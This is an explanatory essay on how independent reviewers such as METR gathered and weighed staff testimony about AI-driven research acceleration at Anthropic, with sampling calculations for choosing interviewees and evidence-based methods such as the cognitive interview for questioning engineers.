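For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models of the four participating companies and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report. METR does not list staff interviews in its account of the process, though it thanks employees at all four companies for helping to work out that process.

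Some of the information consisted of assurances much like those in the 2025 checklist. For instance, the evidence listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) includes statements that the companies did not intentionally train their models' reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's earlier mistake about "negligible" training pressure concerned a closely related point. Nothing in METR's account suggests that METR checked these statements with engineers who had not seen them.

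METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second report seems to have appeared by early December. In November, however, METR published a much deeper study of a single company, and for that study it talked to staff.

### Fifteen interviews in eleven weeks

Anthropic had meanwhile used interviews as evidence itself. Claude Mythos Preview was an unusually large improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.6, which raised the question of whether AI had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. The company attributed the gains it could identify to human researchers. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it said it had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

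The people closest to a discovery know best how they made it, but they also have a reason to take the credit. In this case their employer asked the questions and stood to benefit if they credited themselves rather than the model, since that implied the model posed less risk. An outside interviewer removes the employer's conflict of interest, but staff still have a reason to take the credit.

METR examined the same question between 12 August and 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could also draw on employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

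In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

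*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts interviews with Anthropic's staff, who had no consensus about how much of the acceleration came from AI but could describe how it came about. One researcher recalled that colleagues had often skipped an experiment when it would take a day or two to set up, and said that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The disagreement is useful evidence, because a reviewer who had spoken to only one of these people could have come away far too confident.

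Access to Anthropic's staff and private documents also revealed undisclosed doubts. In August, Anthropic stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

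The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

### How well staff judge AI's effect on their own work

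METR's doubts about calibration go back to a randomised trial it published in July 2025. Experienced open-source developers did real tasks in projects they knew well, with each task randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the trial can't be used to estimate how much AI helps now, but it remains evidence that skilled people can misjudge even the direction of AI's effect on work they have just done.

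Self-reported gains among Anthropic's staff have since climbed steeply. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, heavy users of the model reported a median twofold gain and a mean above three, which a few very high answers must have pulled up. In a thread reposted by the LessWrong user wunan, Hjalmar Wijk of METR suspected the figures were inflated. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees about Mythos Preview, and their median estimate was that it raised their output fourfold. Anthropic believes the true figure is somewhat lower, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. By October, staff who voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls put the average gain at about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence, Brinsa reports.

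These figures aren't directly comparable, because the respondents, the models and the statistics all changed. With 130 respondents, the March survey was eight times the size of the one METR had criticised, but it was about output, so it didn't resolve the problems with the earlier question about replacing an entry-level researcher. The Slack polls used a weaker method, because colleagues can see who reacted with which emoji, and people who find AI exciting may be the most likely to vote.

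It is also unclear what respondents mean by a fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers one straightforward reading, in which the model would be as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work four hours for every hour they work now, without burning out. Few respondents can have had that comparison in mind. Some may be thinking of how fast they write code, which is a poor measure of productivity. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before coding agents arrived, and the company calls that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

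Experiments that staff would once have skipped, like those one researcher mentioned, also inflate estimates of AI speedup. Suppose an experiment that used to take two working days now takes an hour, making the researcher 16 times faster at that task. If it was never worth two days, she would not have done it before, and its value to the company is less than two days of her old work. The more people use AI for such tasks, the more their perceived speedup will exceed the real gain.

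A twelvefold gain at the desk is nevertheless compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of the work needed for a better model by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is then

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/12).

This equals 2 when *f* is about 0.55. So if AI made staff 12 times faster at 55% of the work but didn't speed up the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next, the company would move only twice as fast. The formula is a simplification, since some of the work can happen in parallel, but it shows why a reviewer can't infer a company's rate of progress from its employees' experience.

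Some errors may count against the company. If staff overestimate what AI does for them, they may also overestimate what it could do without them, and a survey would then make automation look closer than it is. Some of the five dissenters in the February survey may have made this mistake. The leading title, the table heading and the selective follow-up would all have pushed answers the other way. Nobody can say which effect was larger, which is a good reason not to base a finding of very low risk on such a survey. Staff can more reliably describe which tasks they now hand over to AI, what they still have to redo, and what delays the next training run.

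### The terms METR accepted

| Review | Evidence from staff | The companies' control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | One structured interview; calls with staff who answered for the company | Mutual nondisclosure agreement and publication review; Anthropic made no changes |
| Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, published in May 2026 | Anthropic's survey of 16 staff; METR saw the questions and summaries of the follow-ups | Mutual nondisclosure agreement, publication review and a general veto; Anthropic made no redactions |
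| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No staff interviews listed | No right to approve the public report, but a right to redact or anonymise non-public information and to leave silently |
| Acceleration of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | About fifteen interviews; employee surveys; Slack polls | Right to redact non-public information, which Anthropic used heavily |

In the 2025 review, METR considered it reasonable for Anthropic to read the text before publication because the material was sensitive. They had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check for leaks of confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions. For the review of the February 2026 report, however, Anthropic could veto publication entirely. METR hopes that developers' checks before publication will be limited to redactions in future. But Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly, at any time,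 that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have noticed if METR's review had never been published.

Companies taking part in the Frontier Risk Report could withdraw for any reason, without the public being told, until they approved the use of their non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left after seeing unwelcome findings. Participants had no right to approve the public report, though they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

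METR also acknowledges that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies made it slower to contest redactions. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It disclosed redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so a number of interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without notice. METR stands by its conclusions but describes the pilot as "not designed to provide robust accountability".

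Anthropic used its right to redact much more heavily in November 2026. METR could share its highest-level conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. The most useful staff interviews may therefore be the hardest to publish, because the researchers who can best explain why progress has sped up are describing the methods that a competitor would want to copy.

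Anthropic could also limit what METR examined by declining individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models for the work. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

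Evaluators' access has continued to widen. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, while Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Evaluators who share an office with engineers for months can have many of the casual conversations that fifteen interviews leave out.

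In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he would have liked fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepts them if they were necessary to get it at all. He also backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then demand the unredacted assessment and question the company's leaders and researchers without Anthropic's consent, which METR needed.

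## Who chooses the interviewees

METR could approach Anthropic's employees directly as well as through the Slack call for volunteers, but many reviewers will have less freedom. Interviewees can reveal only what they know, and the company usually has a much better idea than the reviewer of which employees know what.

### Six ways to choose

The quickest method is to let the company nominate people. Homewood and colleagues recommend that companies appoint a liaison to save time, but a liaison who arranges the interviews can easily end up choosing the interviewees, even in good faith. A manager who needs someone to explain the release process will think of a colleague who is articulate and comfortable with outsiders, and probably not one who lost an argument about the launch date. A company that wants to steer the review can nominate the people who wrote the safety case.

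Volunteers are more independent, but they tend to be people with strong views, favourable or not. A call for volunteers misses people who are busy, frightened or unaware that what they know matters, such as a team that takes a shortcut it considers normal. The company can also influence who volunteers through the wording of the call, the channel it uses and, above all, who sees the replies. To address this last problem, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2025 guidance on assessing a plant's safety culture has staff receive a notice that anyone who wants to talk should contact the inspectors directly.

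A random draw from a staff list takes the choice away from everybody, but it will often miss a concern that only a few people hold. The company can still interfere by supplying an incomplete list or replacing people after the draw. NRC inspectors therefore check that the people who turn up to a group interview are the ones they selected, and question any substitutes.

Choosing interviewees by role, such as the head of security or the owner of the release checklist, ensures that somebody answers questions about each function. But job titles may not show who did the work, and the company may send the official owner of a process that a deputy runs.

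When a review concerns one decision, it makes more sense to choose the people involved in it. This misses anyone who should have been included but wasn't. A reviewer who started with the officials who approved Challenger's launch would have had to look beyond them to find Thiokol's engineers. A company can also keep people from being identified this way by making the decision in a smaller meeting where nobody takes minutes.

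Referral, where each interviewee suggests others, is a good way to find such people. The distribution list on Boisjoly's 1985 memo would have given a reviewer several names to start with. However, people tend to suggest colleagues they like and agree with, which can make one circle's opinion look like the whole company's. If the company nominated the first interviewee, all the later ones may come from the circle it chose. A reviewer can partly correct for this by asking each interviewee to name someone who would disagree with them.

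Nobody appears to have measured how much nomination or self-selection distorts reviews of AI developers. The effect of choosing interviewees at random or by involvement is easier to calculate.

### The chance of hearing a concern

Suppose a developer has 200 staff, five of whom share a concern about a safety test, and a reviewer interviews 20 people at random. If *N* is the number of staff, *K* the number who hold the concern and *n* the number of interviews, the chance of interviewing at least one of the five is

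1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. With these numbers it comes to about 41%.

The person also has to speak. If each of the five would disclose the concern with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that the reviewer hears it is very nearly

1 − (1 − *dn*/*N*)^*K*.

If 10% of staff know about a problem and each would disclose it half the time, the chance that at least one of five randomly chosen interviewees discloses it is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Making people twice as willing to speak helps about as much as interviewing twice as many.

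Suppose that 30 of the 200 worked on the release, including four of the five worried people. The table gives the chance of hearing the concern under three plans for 20 interviews, still assuming that each worried person interviewed has a 50% chance of disclosing it. The last column gives the chance if the reviewer has guessed wrong and none of the five worked on the release.

| Who the 20 interviewees are | Four of the five worked on the release | None of the five did |
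|---|---|---|
| Random draw from all 200 | 23% | 23% |
| Random draw from the 30 who worked on the release | 81% | 0% |
| 15 from those 30, and 5 from the other 170 | 70% | 7% |

A reviewer who drew interviewees from the whole staff would need roughly 110 interviews to match the 81%. The five interviews outside the release team add little protection against a wrong guess about a rare concern, but they are better at detecting a widespread one. If a quarter of the other staff knew that engineers routinely switched off a monitoring tool, five interviews would include at least one of those staff about three times in four.

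These figures are optimistic in one respect, because staff often share the same fear of talking. If there were a 50% chance that all five would talk and otherwise none would, the 81% would fall to 50%.

A company can also defeat a random draw with very little interference. In 92% of draws of 20 people, at most one of the five is selected, so a company that knew who the five were would usually have to declare only one person unavailable, and often nobody.

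Under the NRC's own plan, inspectors interview a random sample of about 20% of the workers and supervisors in the groups closest to the problem and about 10% in the other main groups. They also interview every head of a functional group and all the managers above them. In the example, they would draw 6 of the 30 and 17 of the other 170, and would have only about a 38% chance of hearing the concern, assuming that no group head shared it. The NRC designed these proportions to find attitudes that many people share, and its inspectors disregard what a single interviewee tells them unless other sources support it. A reviewer looking for one undocumented concern at an AI developer should copy the NRC's independence in choosing people, but interview a much larger share of those who did the work.

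### What the reviewer needs to see

Reviewers need to see the company's staff list to choose whom to interview. At assurance level 1, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, the auditor gets an organisation chart and a list of key staff. The chart is useful, but the company decides who counts as key. The NRC asks for complete, current charts with names and contact details, and for the past year's minutes from senior management meetings and the groups that review safety problems.

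For an AI model, the reviewer also needs a list of everyone who worked on it, including those who ran the tests, built the filters and prepared the training data. Invitations and attendance lists for the release meetings show who could have taken part in the decision and who did. The reviewer can then compare these records. If the logs show that someone launched forty test runs but the list of contributors leaves them out, that person is worth interviewing, and it is worth asking why they were left out.

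The list should include contractors. The NRC selects them from the rosters along with employees, and a developer may use outside firms to attack its models before release or to label its data. The list should also include people who left recently, though reaching them raises separate problems.

### Junior staff and people outside the safety team

Senior people can be sincerely wrong about conditions at lower levels of their organization. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, a panel interviewed more than 700 employees, from hourly workers to the chief executive. According to The Independent, the panel concluded that BP's executives had apparently believed they were dealing properly with the risk of such accidents. If the panel had interviewed only those executives, it would have recorded their mistaken belief.

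A panel convened by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, found something similar at Boeing. Its *Expert Panel Review Report* (2024) drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of company documents, and described a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing's written safety procedures followed the international and US frameworks, but the company had not set them up so that all employees understood their own part in them, which a reviewer has to learn from the employees themselves.

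At an AI developer, the safety team has usually written much of the safety case, so its members are partly assessing their own work when interviewed about it. The engineers who keep the models running know whether the monitoring software was on during a given weekend, and the product staff know what they promised a customer. Junior staff may know that a test went badly without knowing that somebody repeated it, which is a reason to interview their managers about the same events.

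### When to stop

Social scientists often stop interviewing when they hear nothing new, a point they call saturation. FHI 360's *Riddle me this* describes an analysis of four sets of interviews from 2002. The first ten interviews produced roughly 80% to 92% of the concepts, and hardly any new ones appeared after 20. *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (Hennink and Kaiser, 2022) reviews later tests of the same question. Excluding a few outliers, the studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, or 12 to 13 on average.

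METR's fifteen or so interviews at Anthropic in 2026 fall within this range, which is reasonable for a question many staff have a view on, such as why research has sped up. But most of the studies covered fairly uniform groups, such as patients with the same disease, and Hennink and Kaiser warn against treating the range as a general rule. A developer's security engineers and biologists are different groups, and a reviewer who applied the range to five different teams would need between 45 and 85 interviews. Understanding a theme can also take more interviews than identifying it. In one study of HIV care, nine interviews were enough to identify 91% of the themes, but fully understanding them took 16 to 24.

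Saturation is also a poor guide to rare concerns. A reviewer who interviews 13 randomly chosen people from a staff of 200 will probably hear every common view, but has only a 29% chance of meeting any of the five worried people. The other interviews will sound repetitive, so the reviewer may conclude that there is nothing left to find.

Some researchers calculate the number of interviews in advance. Hennink and Kaiser list a formula by Galvin that gives this number as ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *R*), where *P* is the desired chance of hearing a theme at least once and *R* is the share of people who hold it. For a 95% chance of hearing a view that 2.5% hold, the formula gives 119 interviews. In a staff of exactly 200, 90 would be enough, because each interview leaves fewer people to draw from. Hennink and Kaiser reject such formulas because researchers seldom know beforehand how common a theme is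 and seldom sample at random. They fear the formulas create "a misleading veil of scientific authenticity".

That is a fair objection to using the formulas for planning. Reviewers can make better use of them after the interviews, to work out how much reassuring answers can prove. If 20 people drawn at random from the 200 all speak candidly and none mentions a particular concern, as many as 26 of the 200 could still hold it, at the usual 95% confidence level.

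Several of the studies held an initial batch of interviews, then stopped once two or three in a row added nothing new. A reviewer could use the same rule, but should apply it to each team separately and continue until they have interviewed everyone whom an interviewee has named as having first-hand knowledge of a problem.

### The company's objections

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and one at the second level $1 million or more. Homewood and colleagues add that reviews also take managers' and lawyers' time, and that some of these burdens are the same for a small company as for a large one. The interviews are a small part of the total. Twenty 90-minute interviews take 30 hours of staff time, or perhaps 60 with preparation. The more serious difficulty is that the reviewer will want to interview the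 same few people the company most needs in the weeks before a launch.

Secrecy is a stronger objection. Developers often keep projects secret from their own staff, and a full list of who works on what would show an outsider which work the company is prioritizing. An interviewer who moves between teams may also carry information between them. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about a dozen a year across all the companies studied, so such incidents seem rare, but a developer's training methods are unusually valuable. Brundage and colleagues suggest reading sensitive material on the company's premises and assigning different auditors to different parts of the business. A reviewer could also choose interviewees from a list that gives teams, roles and dates but no names, and learn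 the names only of those selected.

Staff have their own interests, which may differ from the company's. An employee the reviewer picks did not ask to be involved, and her colleagues may wonder why she was chosen. A random draw gives her an innocent explanation, but she has none if the reviewer chose her for her involvement in the work under review. If only three people ran a test, a remark about it in the report will also be easy to trace. NRC inspectors tell participants in group interviews how they were selected and warn them that details of an event that involved only them could identify them. If a team is small, the reviewer can interview everyone on it so that nobody is singled out.

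### Terms both sides could accept

As a workable compromise, the reviewer could choose from a full list, and the company could object to individual names but would have to record a reason each time. Illness or a deadline would be a reason to postpone an interview. If somebody can't take part at all, the reviewer should choose the replacement. The NRC is a little more lenient, since its inspectors work with the plant to select substitutes for people who are away or too busy. The review could publish how many people it asked for, how many it interviewed and why it did not interview the rest.

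The company may still refuse without a good reason. Brundage and colleagues propose quick independent mediation for disputes about access, and say that auditors should draw adverse inferences from unjustified refusals, as financial auditors do. For interviews, this could mean that the reviewer gives a test no weight in the safety case if the company will not make the engineer who ran it available. The penalty has to be about that severe because a single refusal would often be enough to hide a concern.

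The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can insist on choosing the interviewees because it licenses nuclear plants. A private reviewer has to get the same right written into the contract before the work starts, along with permission to add names later, since the best leads often come from the first few interviews.

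## How to question a witness

An engineer who knows what a reviewer needs may still leave most of it out. Interviewers tend to interrupt, work down a list of narrow questions and stop when the list ends, so witnesses keep their answers short. The cognitive interview is a method of questioning cooperative witnesses that is meant to correct this. The psychologists Edward Geiselman, Ronald Fisher and their colleagues introduced it in 1984 as a set of techniques for searching memory, and later added advice on running the conversation. They designed it for the police, but none of its steps are specific to crime.

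### The cognitive interview, step by step

The interviewer first builds rapport by explaining the interview's purpose and asking an easy, open question about the witness's work. The College of Policing's *Investigative interviewing* (2013), official guidance for police in England and Wales, says that people are more likely to give accurate information if they trust the interviewer's professionalism. A nervous witness also has less attention for remembering because she is thinking about how she is coming across.

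Next, the interviewer hands control to the witness by telling her that she was there and he was not, so she should do most of the talking. The instructions in *The effect of response modality on witness statements* (2024) also let her take as long as she needs and start, pause or stop at any time. Each interruption breaks the concentration she needs to search her memory.

Before the witness describes anything, the interviewer asks her to recreate the context in her mind. *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* (2017) describes the usual prompts, which cover the layout of the scene, the people and objects nearby, and what the witness thought and felt. The interviewer gives these prompts slowly. In *Drawing to Remember*, an experiment with older adults that followed British police training, the interviewer left ten seconds of silence after each one.

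This step draws on encoding specificity, the principle that a cue helps recall if the person stored it along with the event. Recalling one item also makes linked items easier to recall, an effect called spreading activation. An engineer who can't say when a test run crashed may remember that she was on a train and had to ask a colleague to restart the run. The colleague's name may then remind her of what he told her about the cause of the crash.

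The witness may be better at finding such cues than the interviewer, because the interviewer can only guess which surroundings mattered. In *Supporting Witnesses and Victims to Invoke Episodic Retrieval Mode* (2026), witnesses recalled more when they produced their own context cues, by talking or sketching, than when the interviewer supplied them. An engineer could draw the test set-up on a whiteboard while explaining it.

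The interviewer then asks the witness to report everything, including fragments and seemingly trivial details, but not to guess. Witnesses otherwise leave out whatever they think the interviewer already knows or doesn't need, and a trivial detail may lead to an important one. Horry and colleagues (2020), who reviewed trials of a written version of the method, suggest that this instruction lowers witnesses' threshold for mentioning something, so they report more errors along with the extra facts.

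The witness tells the whole story without interruption. The interviewer then asks questions in the order of her account, using her own words. If she mentioned a call, he asks her to picture it again and finishes asking about it before moving on, because each change of subject makes her leave one scene and reconstruct another. He asks open questions before specific ones, since a specific question can plant the detail he is asking about.

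The interviewer can look for anything still missing by asking for the events in another order, usually backwards from the end, or from another person's position. The idea is that one prompt may bring back a memory that another doesn't. Someone telling a story forwards also relies on knowing how such events normally go, and may skip the part that didn't fit. *The cognitive interview* (Milne, Griffiths and colleagues, 2019) reports that British police officers consider these two techniques less effective than recalling the context and reporting everything. Experiments by Coral Dando and colleagues in 2011 linked changing the order to unexpected omissions and errors. A reviewer short of time should drop this step first.

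The interviewer ends by summing up the account, inviting corrections and explaining how to get in touch, because people keep remembering details afterwards. A second interview is often worthwhile. Odinot, Memon and colleagues found that witnesses who had already given one cognitive interview gave new details in another, with little loss of overall accuracy. Having the same person conduct both interviews did not affect the number of correct details.

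### How much more witnesses remember

*The cognitive interview* (Köhnken et al., 1999) combined 42 studies, with 55 comparisons and nearly 2,500 interviewees. People in such studies typically watch a film or a staged event, so the researchers know what happened and can score each detail. Interviewees gave more correct details in a cognitive interview than in a control interview, by 0.87 standard deviations, but also more incorrect details, by 0.28. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a cognitive interview reported more correct details than about 81% of the control group, and more incorrect ones than about 61%.

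The share of reported details that were correct was almost the same, at 85% for the cognitive interview and 82% for the standard one. *The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) reviewed 25 years of research and again found a large gain in correct details and a small rise in errors. Witnesses were no more likely to invent details outright.

Even if the accuracy rate holds steady, an interview that produces more details leaves the reviewer with more wrong ones. Suppose a standard interview produces 50 details, 41 of them correct, and a cognitive interview produces 80, 68 of them correct. The cognitive interview adds 27 correct details and three errors, and the reviewer can't tell from the account which details are wrong. If a finding depends on three separate details, each with an 85% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is only about 61%.

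Köhnken and colleagues found that the method increased correct details more for people who had taken part in an event than for people who had only watched one, which is encouraging for interviews with engineers about their own work. But the enhanced version, which includes the advice on conversation, produced more errors than the original.

Accident researchers have tested written forms based on the same principles. In *Improving workplace incident investigations by enhancing memory recall* (2011), MacLean, Stinson and colleagues showed 196 people a film of a simulated workplace incident. People who used a form based on these principles recalled significantly more correct information than those who used a standard form, but a smaller share of what they recalled was correct.

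*The Self-Administered Witness Interview Tool (SAW-IT)* (MacLean, Gabbert and Hope, 2019) reports a later trial with a better result. Students watched a 78-second film in which a forklift truck hits someone at a blind crossing in a timber yard. Half then wrote an account on a one-page form modelled on a construction company's. The others used a longer form that took them through the context, a free account, a sketch and a checklist of possible factors. Students using the longer form gave an average of 20.0 correct details, compared with 14.3 for the others, and accuracy was 85% in both groups.

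It also produced nearly three times as many opinions (10.9 against 4.0), such as the claim that the driver was going too fast. The researchers left opinions out of the accuracy rate. The trial is also weak because the students knew little about timber yards and wrote their accounts within minutes, and because the analysis excluded 49 of the original 153, who had misjudged background information about the driver.

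### The PEACE model

British police have used the cognitive interview within a wider framework, PEACE, since the early 1990s. A team of police officers and academics devised PEACE in 1992, after several miscarriages of justice had exposed bad interviewing. Its letters stand for the phases of an interview, which CREST's *Turning research into practice in investigative interviewing* lists as planning and preparation; engage and explain; account, clarification and challenge; closing; and evaluation. In the account phase, interviewers use the cognitive interview with witnesses who are willing to talk, and conversation management, a more directive method, with those who are resistant.

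Safety reviewers could most usefully copy the planning and evaluation phases of police interviews. The College of Policing recommends a written plan for every key witness. Before the interview, the police decide what they already know, what they need to establish, and whether to talk to the witness now or wait for other evidence. Afterwards, they assess the information and their own performance. During the interview, they need not accept the first answer and may keep asking as long as they remain fair. When to show a witness a document depends partly on how the reviewer plans to check the witness's account.

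Training alone did not get the police to use the method. All 127,000 operational officers in England and Wales were due to learn it, but a national evaluation in 2001 found that they were not applying much of the training in their work. They interviewed suspects adequately but witnesses poorly. Some officers found the cognitive interview too cumbersome for everyday use, according to REF's *Improvements to the training and professional development of Police in investigative interviewing*, and researchers later developed a shorter version for frontline police.

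Milne and colleagues describe another cause of poor questioning, which is habits carried over from training on suspects. Even officers with advanced training dominated their interviews with witnesses, and some used probing, focused questions on people who were eager to help. They had taken an intensive course on interviewing suspects but only a three-day course on the cognitive interview. Reviewers who learned to question people as lawyers or financial auditors may have the same problem. Practice with feedback probably helps. *A field study of police officers' use of the cognitive interview* examined 80 Canadian interviews and found that trained officers generally questioned witnesses better than untrained ones.

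### The critical decision method

The cognitive interview is good at recovering what happened, but a reviewer also needs to know why a decision seemed right to the person who made it. Experienced people often find this hard to explain because they recognise a situation without consciously comparing options. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* describes a technique that Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed in 1988 to study how fire commanders make decisions. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) reports that researchers soon also used it with design engineers and computer programmers.

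*Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) describes an interview that goes through one difficult incident four times. The interviewee, who must have been the decision-maker, starts by telling the story from beginning to end. The interviewer warns that their notes probably contain mistakes, then uses them to tell the story back. Together they correct it and mark the turning points on a timeline. In one study, the interviewer asked emergency commanders to imagine the key scenes of a Hollywood film about the incident.

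On the third pass, they stop at each turning point, and the interviewer asks what information the person had, why they trusted it, which other actions they considered, and whether colleagues disagreed. On the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what a novice would have done. The study of emergency commanders took more than 51 hours for 31 people, about 100 minutes each.

PagerDuty, which sells software for handling computer outages, partly uses this method in its advice on interviewing engineers. It recommends talking to people one at a time, because their accounts of what happened and why will differ, and those differences often lead to the most productive discussion. AI developers run similar reviews after their own outages, so many of their engineers would find such an interview familiar.

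Brown and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may make up a stronger rationale afterwards, but reply that the method is meant to show how a person dealt with an incident, not to establish exactly what happened. That may be enough for research on expertise, but a safety reviewer has to know whether the stated reason existed at the time. It helps to ask whom the decision-maker told about it before the outcome was known. Answers to "what if" questions are even harder to verify, and the reviewer should treat them as opinions.

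### What corrupts memory before the interview

A witness's account can become less reliable before the reviewer arrives, because people forget fastest soon after an event and a long delay gives them more time to pick up other people's versions. MacLean, Gabbert and Hope describe how the rail industry deals with this. A driver who misses a signal may have to write a report at the end of the shift, give a first interview within 24 hours and give a full one in about a week.

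A reviewer who comes months after a release can't do that, but the developer could ask everyone involved to write a private account in the same week. Early accounts also seem to protect memory. The same paper cites a 2017 review of 15 studies of a written cognitive interview for crime witnesses. The review found that witnesses who filled in the form early also gave considerably more correct details in a later interview.

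Leading questions can change what a witness reports. In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars had been going, varying only the verb. The average estimate was about 32 miles an hour when the cars had "contacted" each other and about 41 when they had "smashed" into each other. In a second experiment, they asked 150 students a week after the film whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit".

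False information hidden in a question can have a stronger effect. Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns (1978) showed students slides of a car at a road sign, then asked them a question that mentioned either the right sign or a different one. When the students later chose between two slides, 75% of those whose question had mentioned the right sign chose correctly, compared with 41% of the others. Psychologists still argue about whether the false detail alters the memory or fills a gap in it, but the reviewer gets a wrong answer in either case.

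Witnesses also influence one another. Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan (2003) showed pairs of people the same event filmed from different angles, so each person saw some details their partner could not. Of those who discussed the event with their partner, 71% later reported at least one detail they had only heard about. Discussion made no significant difference in the 2011 workplace experiment, but those witnesses had all watched the same film, so they may have had fewer mistaken details to pass on. Colleagues at an AI developer are more like the pairs in the 2003 study, because each sees a different part of a release and they talk about it for weeks.

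Company briefings are another source of contamination. In the forklift trial, some students read after the film that the driver had caused earlier accidents, and they attributed 47% of the cause to him. Those who read that he had a clean record attributed 27% to him. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many details they got right. A company's internal summary of an incident could likewise change what engineers believe caused it without changing the facts they report. The trial was too small to test whether the better form reduced this bias.

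Prior knowledge of staff can bias reviewers too. *Investigating Industrial Investigators* (MacLean, 2013) found that professional investigators usually know the people and equipment involved in an accident and consider this mostly helpful. In its experiments, hearing about a worker's safety record could bias the conclusions of both students and professionals. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices for months will hear which staff are said to be careless or to complain too much, so it makes sense for a colleague who hasn't heard this to conduct some of the interviews.

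The best precaution is to interview people separately and early, before they read the company's account. If that is no longer possible, the reviewer can ask each witness what she has read, whom she has talked to, and which parts of her story she saw for herself. People are often unsure where a memory came from, so the answers will be incomplete.

### Questions about an unfinished test

Suppose a developer released a model on a Friday after completing only 60 of 100 planned runs of a test of whether the model could break into computer networks on its own. The reviewer is interviewing the engineer who ran the test.

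| Poor question | What is wrong with it | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you release the model without finishing the test? | It treats her as the person who decided, and asks for a defence before an account | Please tell me everything you remember about that test, from setting it up until the release. |
| Did managers put pressure on you? | It suggests an answer and can end with "no" | What happened between the 60th run and the release? |
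| The other 40 runs wouldn't have changed anything, would they? | It invites reassurance | What did you expect the other 40 runs to show, and why? |
| Did anyone raise concerns, and did the committee discuss them? | It asks two things at once, and "raise concerns" sounds like a formal complaint | What did you say to other people about the test that week? |
| Do you normally finish tests before a release? | It invites her to state the rule | Which tests were still running when the previous model came out? |

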